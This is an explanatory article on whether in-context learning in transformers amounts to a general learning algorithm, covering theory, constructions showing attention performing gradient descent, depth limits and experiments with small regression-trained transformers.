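# Does in-context learning implement a general-purpose learning algorithm inside transformers?

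## In-context learning and the idea of a general learner

In-context learning occurs when material in a language model's prompt improves its performance on a task without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a chatbot may give better answers after a user pastes in a few worked examples. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI didn't design GPT-3 to learn from prompts and trained it only to predict the next piece of text.

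That training may have given the network a general-purpose learner, a single procedure that learns from examples across a wide range of problems, including kinds it was not trained on. Or it may have produced something narrower that behaves in much the same way.

### What happens in a forward pass

GPT-3 and most large language models since are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about 0.7 of a word on average in GPT-3), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-3 uses 12,288 numbers per token and can take in 2,048 tokens at once. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer first moves information between positions using an operation called attention, then uses a small neural network to rework the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector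 into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention works by matching. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_i$ at position $i$ with the key $k_j$ at every position $j$ up to that point, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

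Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the softmax turns the scores into shares. Position $i$ then receives the sum of the values from all those positions, each multiplied by its share, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Each layer of GPT-3 runs 96 of these attention units, called heads, in parallel.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The weights, which include the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, are the same for every prompt. The activations, the temporary numbers the model computes during the pass, depend on the prompt and are discarded with it. Anything a model learns in context must therefore be stored in the activations.

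Here is a small case, shortened from a prompt about film reviews that Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, used as an illustration:

```
Contains no wit       → Foo
Very good viewing     → Bar
A smile on your face  →
```

The right continuation is "Bar". The two labels are programmers' placeholder words with no connection to praise or blame, so the model has to infer the pairing from the lines above. The last position could attend strongly to the earlier review with a similar tone and copy the label that followed it, though real models may do this quite differently.

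Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) define in-context learning much more widely in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, counting any case in which earlier context lowers the error of later predictions. This includes following an instruction, continuing a time series and working out what a pronoun refers to. It even includes a simple memory task, in which a network sees a pattern and must reproduce it after a delay; a network trained on this task can store and return patterns it never saw in training. Most of the theory deals only with input-output pairs followed by a new input, so proofs about such pairs cover only a small part of what chatbots do with context.

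### An outer loop and an inner loop

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 as a case of meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The outer loop is pretraining, the long phase of next-token prediction on a large body of text, which changes the weights. The inner loop runs inside the forward pass on a single sequence, where the weights stay fixed and the examples in the prompt influence the prediction. Ordinary text sometimes repeats the same small task, as in a column of sums or a list of corrected spellings. A model that picks up the pattern partway through predicts the rest better, so pretraining favors weights that support an inner loop, even though the training objective is only to predict the next token.

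*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a survey of how neural networks combine parts into wholes, notes that the inner procedure can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, updating rule or built-in preferences among solutions. The survey also links the inner loop to "mesa-optimization", a term from AI safety. A mesa-optimizer usually means a trained model that itself runs an optimization process with its own objective. This is a stronger claim than that a model learns from its prompt, so evidence of in-context learning is not automatically evidence of mesa-optimization.

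The survey also notes that when a network seems to generalize in context, the problem can be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one. Suppose a network has trained on a million artificial puzzles of one type and is then given another of that type. It has to work out the answer from the prompt, but it has already practiced on a million similar puzzles. Much of the disagreement about general learning depends on which of these two kinds of novelty people mean.

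### Recognizing a task and learning one

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. Brown and colleagues say in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from training. They saw a spectrum between the two, with translation clearly learned in pretraining, and unscrambling words or using an invented word probably not.

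*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the names still used for the two ends of the spectrum, task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means using examples to identify a task that the model can already do. Suppose a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then offers "goodbye". The model cannot have learned French from two pairs, but it can use them to recognize that the user wants French. Task learning means using examples to acquire a mapping that the model did not already have, as with Foo and Bar.

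The difference can be put exactly. Under pure task recognition the model uses the collection of inputs $x_i$ and the collection of labels $y_i$, but not the information about which label belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

One way to test this is to scramble the labels among the examples. A model that only recognizes tasks will still call a great film "positive" after a prompt that labeled great films "negative", while a model that learns the mapping will become less accurate.

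The boundary between task recognition and task learning is less clear than the equation suggests. In the Foo and Bar prompt, the model can already sort reviews by tone, and only the labels are new. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might be relating the pattern to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. A model can also do both. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning overall.

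The best evidence for task learning in the GPT-3 paper came from word puzzles. In one of them, the model had to recover a word, such as "succession", with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between adjacent letters. GPT-3 got 8% right from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign of learning during use, since such an artificial task is unlikely to appear in web text, though they could not rule out that it did. But GPT-3 stayed below 1% at reversing the letters of a word, however many examples it saw. Tokenization may be partly responsible, because the model receives chunks of words rather than letters. Still, it is hard to call a learner general when it picks up one simple letter rule and gets nowhere with another. These results are from 2020 and reveal little about current models, but they show what kind of evidence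 people were arguing over.

### What Branwen and nostalgebraist disagreed about

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued from these results that GPT-3's meta-learning was a sign of general ability arising from scale. He reasoned roughly that a network trained on little data finds shortcuts, because memorizing is the easiest way to reduce error. With enough varied data, memorizing stops working, because no network can store every sum on the internet, and at some point the simplest way to predict the sums is to do arithmetic. The same applies to learning itself. If the text contains countless slightly different procedures, learning them one at a time becomes impractical, and the network does better with a general procedure for learning. Branwen thought the change could come as a phase transition, with GPT-2 too small or too briefly trained to have reached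 it and GPT-3 past it. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that the change would happen between those two models, or who could say what the next drop in error would bring.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who ran a language-model bot on Tumblr and had read many thousands of its outputs, was not persuaded that any affordable increase in scale makes a model noticeably smarter. *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) accepts that error will keep falling with scale and that perfect text prediction would require most human abilities. But few-shot results are weak evidence that a larger model is noticeably smarter if the examples in a prompt mostly clarify what the user is asking for. To support this reading of the examples, nostalgebraist cited experiments by another writer, janus, on translation from French. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it didn't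 attempt a translation, and once the prompt made the request clear enough, further examples didn't help. Nostalgebraist also argued that GPT-3 with examples did only about as well on most benchmark tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after ordinary training on each task.

Neither essay has held up completely. By the time nostalgebraist published the draft, four months after writing it, he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He added that preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, did show sudden jumps on some tasks at around 100 billion weights. He had also expected larger models to stay weak at abstract reasoning, and they did not. But that mistake doesn't undermine his point about examples, since a model can become very capable while its prompts still mostly select among things it learned in training. Branwen was right that scaling would continue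 to improve models, but that doesn't by itself show that a generic learning procedure was the reason.

Whether in-context learning is a general-purpose algorithm matters for how abruptly AI could advance. If prediction training alone can produce a general learner, one change in method or one more step in scale might improve a model's performance on many tasks at once, including tasks no one thought to test. If models mainly recognize what they have already learned, new abilities should arrive more piecemeal, as training data comes to cover them, and developers would have a better chance of anticipating them. The truth could lie in between, and abilities can also jump for reasons unrelated to in-context learning.

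### How general can a learner be?

The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner does well on every problem. Suppose ten objects are each labeled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of nine. Two complete labelings fit what it has seen, one with the tenth object labeled 0 and one with it labeled 1. If every labeling is equally likely, any guess about the tenth is right half the time. By the same reasoning, every learner scores 50% on examples it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

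Almost all of the possible datasets that the theorem treats as equally likely are noise, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems while failing on noise, which has no pattern to learn. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks designed for images on tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, and found that the networks' preference for simplicity carried over. They also found that GPT-3 favors simple number sequences, as do untrained language models with random weights.

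Generality is therefore a matter of degree. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) offers a usable definition. A learning algorithm is a rule that takes a set of examples and a new input, returns a prediction, and predicts better as the set grows. It is general-purpose if it does this over a wide range of tasks, though the definition necessarily leaves open how wide that range must be.

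### Four tests

Building on that definition, the evidence for a general learner inside a transformer can be held against four tests:

1. The model acquires input-output mappings that its training did not contain.
2. It copes with out-of-distribution tasks, which are tasks of a kind that the training data did not contain.
3. It keeps improving as examples accumulate.
4. One mechanism does this work in different domains.

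People often conflate new mappings with out-of-distribution tasks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reserves the phrase "true ICL" for success on a task that was not among the pretraining tasks, and calls that out-of-distribution generalization. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) is stricter and distinguishes unseen tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks from those drawn from a different one. If a network trains on straight lines with slopes between 1 and 2, a line with an unseen slope of 1.37 is a new mapping, while a line with a slope of −5 or a parabola is out of distribution. The stricter usage is more helpful because success on new mappings doesn't guarantee success on out-of-distribution tasks. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and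 Asher (2025) trained transformers to fit polynomials from noise-free examples that fully determined the answer. The models were near-perfect on familiar ranges but got sharply worse when the inputs or the functions shifted.

Steady improvement with more examples suggests that a model is learning a task rather than just recognizing it, because extra examples help little after recognition. Once the model has recognized that the user wants French, for example, the hundredth word pair adds little information. But steady improvement doesn't prove learning. Kirsch and colleagues describe networks that improve with more examples only on tasks very similar to their training tasks, which they call task identification. Improvement is therefore stronger evidence of learning when the model hasn't been trained on that kind of task.

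A common mechanism is the hardest thing to establish, because a network could do well on everything else by using many special-purpose procedures. Behavior can still give hints. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a large set of experiments and argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that its accuracy varies too much between formally similar tasks for it to be an all-purpose method. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) likewise concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorization but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. To go further, researchers need an account of what the forward pass computes.

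Researchers have proposed three accounts of how in-context learning works. In the gradient-descent account, attention layers carry out gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that also trains the weights, on a temporary model held in the activations. In the Bayesian account, which the Stanford AI Lab blog set out for GPT-3, the model uses the examples as evidence about which hidden task produced the text. In the retrieval account, attention heads find earlier passages resembling the current one and copy what came next. All three could be partly true, either of different models or of the same model described at different levels. The gradient-descent account would give the strongest support to the idea of a general learner, because gradient descent already works on a very wide range of problems when engineers run it deliberately.

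## Proofs that attention can carry out learning algorithms

The gradient-descent account can be right only if attention can perform gradient descent. This isn't obvious, because attention compares vectors and adds up values, while gradient descent measures errors and corrects them. Since 2022, several groups have shown that it can by writing down specific weights and proving that a transformer with those weights runs a known learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt.

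Most of the proofs concern linear regression, where the label is a sum of the input's entries, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the learner has to find the coefficients from examples. Textbooks call these coefficients weights, but this section uses "coefficients" to avoid confusion with the transformer's own weights.

### One step by hand

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the label of 3. The labels are twice the inputs, so the right answer is 6. A linear model with one coefficient $w$ predicts $wx$. Start it at $w = 0$ and take half the sum of squared errors as the loss:

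$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w = 0$ the slope of the loss is $(0-2)\cdot 1 + (0-4)\cdot 2 = -10$. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the learning rate from $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ becomes 1 and the model predicts 3.0 for the query. At $w = 1$ the slope is −5, so a second step brings $w$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each further step halves the prediction's remaining distance to 6.

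### The same step as attention

Because $w$ started at zero, the first step amounts to setting $w = 0.1\sum_i y_i x_i$. Multiplying by the query $x_q = 3$ gives the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = 0.1\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q) = 0.1\,[\,2\,(1\cdot 3) + 4\,(2\cdot 3)\,] = 0.1\,(6 + 24) = 3.0$$

This is an attention sum, in which each example contributes its label multiplied by how strongly its input matches the query. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, computes a sum of this form, $\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q)$. If the keys are the example inputs, the query vector is the new input, and the values are the labels times 0.1, the layer outputs 3.0.

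von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the full construction. Each token holds an input together with its label, and the query token holds (3, 0). The key and query matrices keep the input and blank out the label. The value matrix keeps the label, with its sign flipped. A last matrix multiplies by the learning rate divided by the number of examples, because their loss is an average; a learning rate of 0.2 over two examples gives the 0.1 used here. The layer then updates every token by the same rule:

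$$(x_j,\; y_j) \;\leftarrow\; (x_j,\; y_j - \Delta w\, x_j), \qquad \Delta w = 0.1\sum_i y_i x_i$$

In the example $\Delta w$ is 1 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second:

| Token | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second example | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Query | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −4.5) |

Flipping the sign of the query's label gives 3.0 and then 4.5, as before. The layer subtracts from each label the part that the improved model already accounts for, and the next layer works on the remainder. This is equivalent to updating the model, since $w = 1$ makes the same errors on the old labels as $w = 0$ makes on the new ones, but no token ever holds the coefficient. Stacking $K$ such layers gives $K$ steps. Only the examples supply keys and values, because otherwise the second layer would treat the provisional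 answer as a label.

The construction differs from a real language model in important ways. With an ordinary softmax, the scores 3 and 6 would become shares of about 5% and 95%, and the layer would output an average label of about 3.9. An average of 2 and 4 can't reach 6, so another part of the network would have to rescale it. Real prompts also tend to put an input and its label in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one extra attention layer, placed earlier, can merge the two.

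The restriction to straight lines is easier to lift. If the small neural network inside a transformer layer first turns $x$ into features $m(x)$, the attention step performs gradient descent on a linear model of those features. With the features $x$ and $x^2$, it can fit parabolas. But training fixes the weights that compute the features, so what the transformer can learn from a prompt depends on which features it acquired in training.

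The sum that produced 3.0 also fits the retrieval account, since it weights stored labels by similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that a single step from zero is equivalent to kernel smoothing, a classical method of this kind. They consider the description limited because it is based on a single layer. From the second layer on, the values are leftover errors instead of labels, and plain lookup doesn't use such errors.

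### Ridge regression, one example at a time

Linear regression also has an exact solution, and Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, showed how a transformer can compute it. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the squared error. The penalty keeps the coefficients small, which helps when examples are few or noisy. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs, the solution is

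$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

In the running example, $X^\top X = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $X^\top y = 2 + 8 = 10$. With $\lambda = 1$, the coefficient is 10/6 and the prediction is 5.0, which is below the true value of 6 because of the penalty.

The hard part is the inverse, which for $d$ input entries means inverting a $d \times d$ matrix. Akyürek and colleagues avoid doing this in one go by using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which corrects a known inverse when one more example $u$ arrives:

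$$(A + uu^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}uu^\top A^{-1}}{1 + u^\top A^{-1}u}$$

The only division is by a single number. In the example, the inverse starts at $1/\lambda = 1$. Input 1 reduces it to $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, and input 2 reduces it to $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$, which is the inverse of $5 + 1$.

To run this inside a transformer, Akyürek and colleagues define four elementary operations: copying numbers from one position to another, multiplying matrices, dividing by a number, and applying a fixed linear map. They prove that one ordinary transformer layer, including softmax, can do any of them. A fixed number of layers is then enough to process one example. This construction is closer to a real transformer than linear attention is, but it needs a larger transformer. The vectors must hold about $d^2$ numbers to store the inverse, compared with about $d$ for gradient descent, and every further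 example needs another group of layers. They describe their results as bounds on the size that suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

### Choosing among algorithms

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers can implement learning algorithms other than ridge regression. They replace the softmax with a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone. By adding up ReLUs from several heads, an attention layer can approximate the slope of many different loss functions, so one layer can take a gradient step on any of them. For convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one, $L + 1$ layers approximate $L$ steps, and the approximation errors add up instead of multiplying. This covers logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels, and a variant of the same step covers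 the Lasso, which sets many regression coefficients to zero. A transformer can also take gradient steps on a two-layer neural network held in its activations, but that loss isn't convex and the guarantee is much weaker.

Bai and colleagues then show that a single transformer can choose a suitable ridge penalty for each prompt. Suppose the labels have noise of size 0.1 in some prompts and 0.5 in others. The best penalty grows with the square of the noise. With as many examples as input entries, it is 0.01 for the less noisy prompts and 0.25 for the noisier ones, so no single penalty suits both. Their transformer sets some of the examples aside and runs ridge regression on the rest with every candidate penalty in parallel. Three more layers compare the candidates' errors on the examples set aside and output the prediction of the best candidate or a blend of the near-best. As the number of examples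 grows, the transformer's error approaches the lowest that any method could achieve.

In another construction, the transformer first checks whether every label is 0 or 1. If so, it runs logistic regression, and otherwise it almost always runs linear regression. The check takes one attention layer with six heads.

This is some way towards a general learner, but the weights still determine which algorithms the network can choose from. A network that holds linear and logistic regression, with a switch between them, is closer to a set of special-purpose procedures than to one mechanism that works across domains. Comparing candidates on held-out examples is the more general of the two ideas because it works with any set of candidates, but it can't produce a method outside that set.

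### The best single layer

All these weights are hand-picked. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, instead looked for the weights that give a single layer of linear attention the lowest average error on random linear regression problems. They found that the best layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also analyzes the best single layer of linear attention, for data with a different distribution.

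If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and the prompt holds $n$ examples, the best step size in that direction is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

If two input entries have variances 1 and 100, a single learning rate small enough for the high-variance entry would hardly move the coefficient of the low-variance one. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives steps of about 0.99 and 0.01, which cancel the difference in scale. With 100 examples, the first step drops to about 0.50 because the second term in the denominator shrinks the steps when data is scarce.

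When every direction has variance 1, the step size on the average loss becomes $n/(n+d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of input entries. With two examples and one input entry, the step size is 0.5. On the running example, a layer with this step size reaches $w = 2.5$ and predicts 7.5, which is too high by 1.5. The step size suits inputs whose squares average 1, and here they average 2.5. If the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8) instead, the rule is still doubling, but the layer reaches $w = 10$ and predicts 30 for an input of 3.

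So a layer can perform gradient descent and still fail on out-of-distribution tasks. An engineer who saw the error growing rapidly would lower the learning rate, but here training has fixed the learning rate in the weights, and the prompt can't change it. Gradient descent is so widely useful partly because people adjust it to each problem, and these one-layer constructions have no way to make that adjustment.

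### Wider classes of functions, and learning from scores

*Transformers as Statisticians* relies mostly on convex problems, where gradient descent reliably reaches the best answer. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, went further with a universal approximation theorem. They fix a class of functions, roughly those that don't wiggle too fast, and construct one set of weights that works for every function in it. The weights supply $n$ features from which a weighted sum can closely match any function in the class. The layers then find the right sum for the prompt by solving a problem like the Lasso. That search is convex even when the functions themselves are complicated. With $N$ examples and $L$ layers, the average squared error is at most about

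$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}} + \frac{n}{L} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon|}{n}$$

where $|\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon|$ measures how rich the class is. A richer class needs more features, and more features need more layers. "Universal" therefore means universal within a class chosen in advance, which is all that the no-free-lunch theorems leave room for.

Some prompts list earlier attempts with scores instead of inputs with labels. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct weights for this case, in which an attempt's score determines how much attention it gets:

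$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\, y_i$$

Here $h$ is the vector from which the model produces its next output, $y_i$ is the vector for attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its score and $\eta$ is a learning rate. If two attempts score 9 and 1, subtracting the average gives +4 and −4, and the update moves $h$ towards the first attempt and away from the second. The update resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning rule that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The match is exact only if the scores average zero and the model's output layer has a particularly simple form. Kaneko and Baldwin present the theorem as showing that such weights exist and don't claim that pretrained models use them.

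### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an identity that needs no special weights. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the small neural network that follows attention in a transformer layer, or block. Call the attention output at the query position $A(C, x)$ when the context $C$ is present and $A(x)$ when it is absent. Define

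$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

A block with weights $W$ gives exactly the same output with the context as a block with weights $W + \Delta W$ gives without it. This holds because multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W[A(C,x) - A(x)]$, which is what the context would have added.

With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose $W = 4$ and the context changes the attention output from 2 to 5. The network then receives $4 \times 5 = 20$. The formula gives $\Delta W = 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 / 4 = 6$, and $(4 + 6) \times 2$ is also 20.

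For real matrices, $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. Engineers use similarly small changes to edit facts in a model. The version above is for a simplified block, and a more realistic one also needs an added vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the prompt, later blocks, and layer normalization, a rescaling step that real transformers use.

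This identity is too general to explain learning by itself. It holds for a prompt of random words and for an untrained network with random weights. It also holds for recurrent networks, an older design that tends to learn poorly from context. The formula gives a different update matrix for each query, whereas gradient descent on the two examples gives $w = 1$ whatever the query is. Dherin and colleagues also show that the updates from successive tokens take the form of gradient descent, but in the June 2026 revision they point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way.

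Their other evidence is more relevant to learning. With suitable weights and linear attention, their update reduces to the gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. They also fitted one fixed matrix to as many as 100 queries, and it nearly reproduced the context's effect on new queries. All of this depends on what the attention layer has learned to extract from examples. The identity restates the result as a change of weights, but it doesn't explain why that change should improve the prediction.

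### The depth limit

If each layer performs one gradient step, a transformer can take no more steps than it has layers, however long the prompt is. This is because a layer can only use what the layers below it have computed, so extra tokens only add computation that runs in parallel. A longer prompt still makes each step better, since each step uses all the examples.

How much this matters depends on the problem. Suppose the loss is 100 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. The learning rate must be small enough for the steep direction, so each step removes only about 1% of the error in the shallow one. After 96 steps, one for each layer of GPT-3, 38% of that error is left. Reducing it to 1% takes 459 steps. The ratio of the two curvatures is the condition number, and *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024)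 notes that plain gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to it. Similarly, to guarantee an error of at most 1% of the largest allowed prediction, the ridge regression theorem of Bai and colleagues needs about 94 layers at a condition number of 10 and about 923 at 100. Preconditioning helps if all the training tasks share the imbalance, but not if it is specific to one prompt.

Other algorithms gain more per layer. For a restricted kind of linear transformer, *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that the necessary depth grows only with the square root of the condition number, and that nothing in that family can do better. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a less restricted transformer can run $k$ iterations of Newton's method in $k$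 layers plus a constant number. For regression, this method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $X^\top X$ by replacing it with $2M - M X^\top X M$. Starting from $M = 0.1$ in the running example, its predictions soon pull ahead of gradient descent:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
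| 5 | 5.813 | 6.000 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the fraction that remains. Nine Newton iterations are enough for the problem that took 459 gradient steps. The depth limit is therefore a limit on sequential computation, and how much a transformer can learn within it depends on the algorithm.

It also applies only to a single forward pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass for every token and can read back what it wrote. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a one-layer linear transformer that has to recover the coefficients themselves. In one pass, the transformer can do no better than a single gradient step, which leaves a substantial error when examples are scarce. Writing out intermediate results lets it take more steps. Chen, Ganti and colleagues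 show in *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent* that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any number of gradient steps this way, even to train a deep neural network.

The forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* claims that a frozen transformer cannot use its activations alone to imitate a learning algorithm that changes its own weights over millions of steps. The depth limit supports this claim for a transformer that copies the algorithm step by step in a single pass. It doesn't rule out reaching a similar result in fewer steps, as Newton's method does, or spreading the work over many written tokens. Proofs about linear regression don't establish whether either approach would be enough for learning on that scale.

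### Whether training finds these weights

A proof that a transformer can run an algorithm does not show that a particular trained transformer runs it. Transformers can carry out many procedures, including narrow ones that look up memorized answers.

For a single layer of linear attention, the weights with the lowest error perform a gradient step, and Ahn and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that training converges to them. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues prove the weaker result that weights performing one preconditioned step per layer are a critical point of the training loss, where small changes to the weights don't change the loss to first order. Training could stop there or somewhere else. Bai and colleagues prove that a moderate number of training sequences is enough to get close to the best achievable error, but they assume that training finds the weights that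 fit those sequences best, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. Low error also wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses, since different procedures can make nearly the same predictions.

Language models differ even more from the models in these proofs. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that the work of von Oswald and colleagues concerns small models, usually with one layer, trained on toy regression problems, and provides little evidence about GPT. Dai and colleagues claimed that GPT models perform a kind of gradient descent, but that claim needs evidence from inside those models. Small transformers trained only on regression are much easier to check, because researchers can compare their weights with the construction entry by entry.

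## Small transformers trained on regression

To find out which algorithm training produces, researchers train small transformers on nothing but artificial regression problems. They know the right answer to every prompt, so they can compare the network with textbook methods and then look inside it. Most of this work builds on an experiment by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*

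### The standard experiment

Garg and colleagues draw a new random function for every training prompt. In the linear case, the function has 20 coefficients drawn from a bell curve, and each input is a list of 20 numbers drawn the same way. The prompt alternates inputs and labels, and the network has to predict each label from everything before it. Since the coefficients are new each time, the network has to work them out from the examples.

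The network has 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, about 18,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Its inputs are vectors of numbers rather than text. Training lasts 500,000 steps of 64 prompts, each with its own function, for a total of 32 million functions. The first prompts use inputs with only five nonzero entries, and later ones gradually add the rest. Without this easy start, the error stays flat for a long period that varies from run to run, then falls sharply.

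Garg and colleagues scale the errors so that always predicting zero scores 1. Twenty noise-free examples are just enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares, the standard exact method, makes no error. The transformer's error is 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorizing the training tasks can't explain this, because even the best of the 32 million coefficient lists from training would give an error of about 0.2. A single plain gradient step can't explain it either, because averaging the products of labels and inputs, which amounts to one step from zero, does far worse than the transformer.

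They also trained separate networks on three other classes of function:

| Function class | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 3 of 20 coefficients nonzero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees, four levels deep | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training the same kind of network) |

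The transformer beat XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small trees, at learning decision trees, but part of its advantage came from specializing. It had trained on millions of trees of the same shape as the test trees, in which every branch depends on whether one input entry is positive. XGBoost starts each problem without that knowledge. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error halved to 0.31, which was still higher than the transformer's.

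The transformer trained on small neural networks is more relevant to generality because it could also learn linear functions. Its error on them was 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100, about the same as that of an ordinary neural network trained on the same examples. Linear functions differ only modestly from its training tasks, since a two-layer network can represent them exactly.

Garg and colleagues also changed the inputs of the linear problems after training. In one test, the examples all came from one region of the input space and the query usually came from another. The error with 40 examples rose only to 0.004, whereas a method that looks up the nearest examples would have done much worse. When they added noise to the labels, the transformer's error had a bump near 20 examples, as it does for least squares. But tripling the coefficients raised the transformer's error from 0.0006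 to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Least squares gives exact answers at any scale, so the transformer behaves like least squares only near the scale of its training data.

### How to infer the algorithm

The simplest way to identify the algorithm is to compare the network's predictions with those of known methods. This works best when the examples don't fully determine the coefficients, because with plentiful clean data every good method gives the same answer. Suppose there are two coefficients and a single example, with input (1, 1) and label 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit, and for the input (3, 1) they predict 6, 2 and 4. Least squares by convention picks the smallest coefficients that fit, (1, 1), and predicts 4. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 shrinks them further and predicts 2.7. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 predicts 0.8.

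Researchers also measure how much the prediction changes when each entry of the query changes, which they call sensitivity. For a linear rule, the sensitivities are the coefficients. The cosine similarity between two rules' sensitivities is 1 when they differ only by a positive scale factor. Akyürek and colleagues fit a linear model to the network's predictions on many queries that share the same examples, to estimate the coefficients that the predictions imply.

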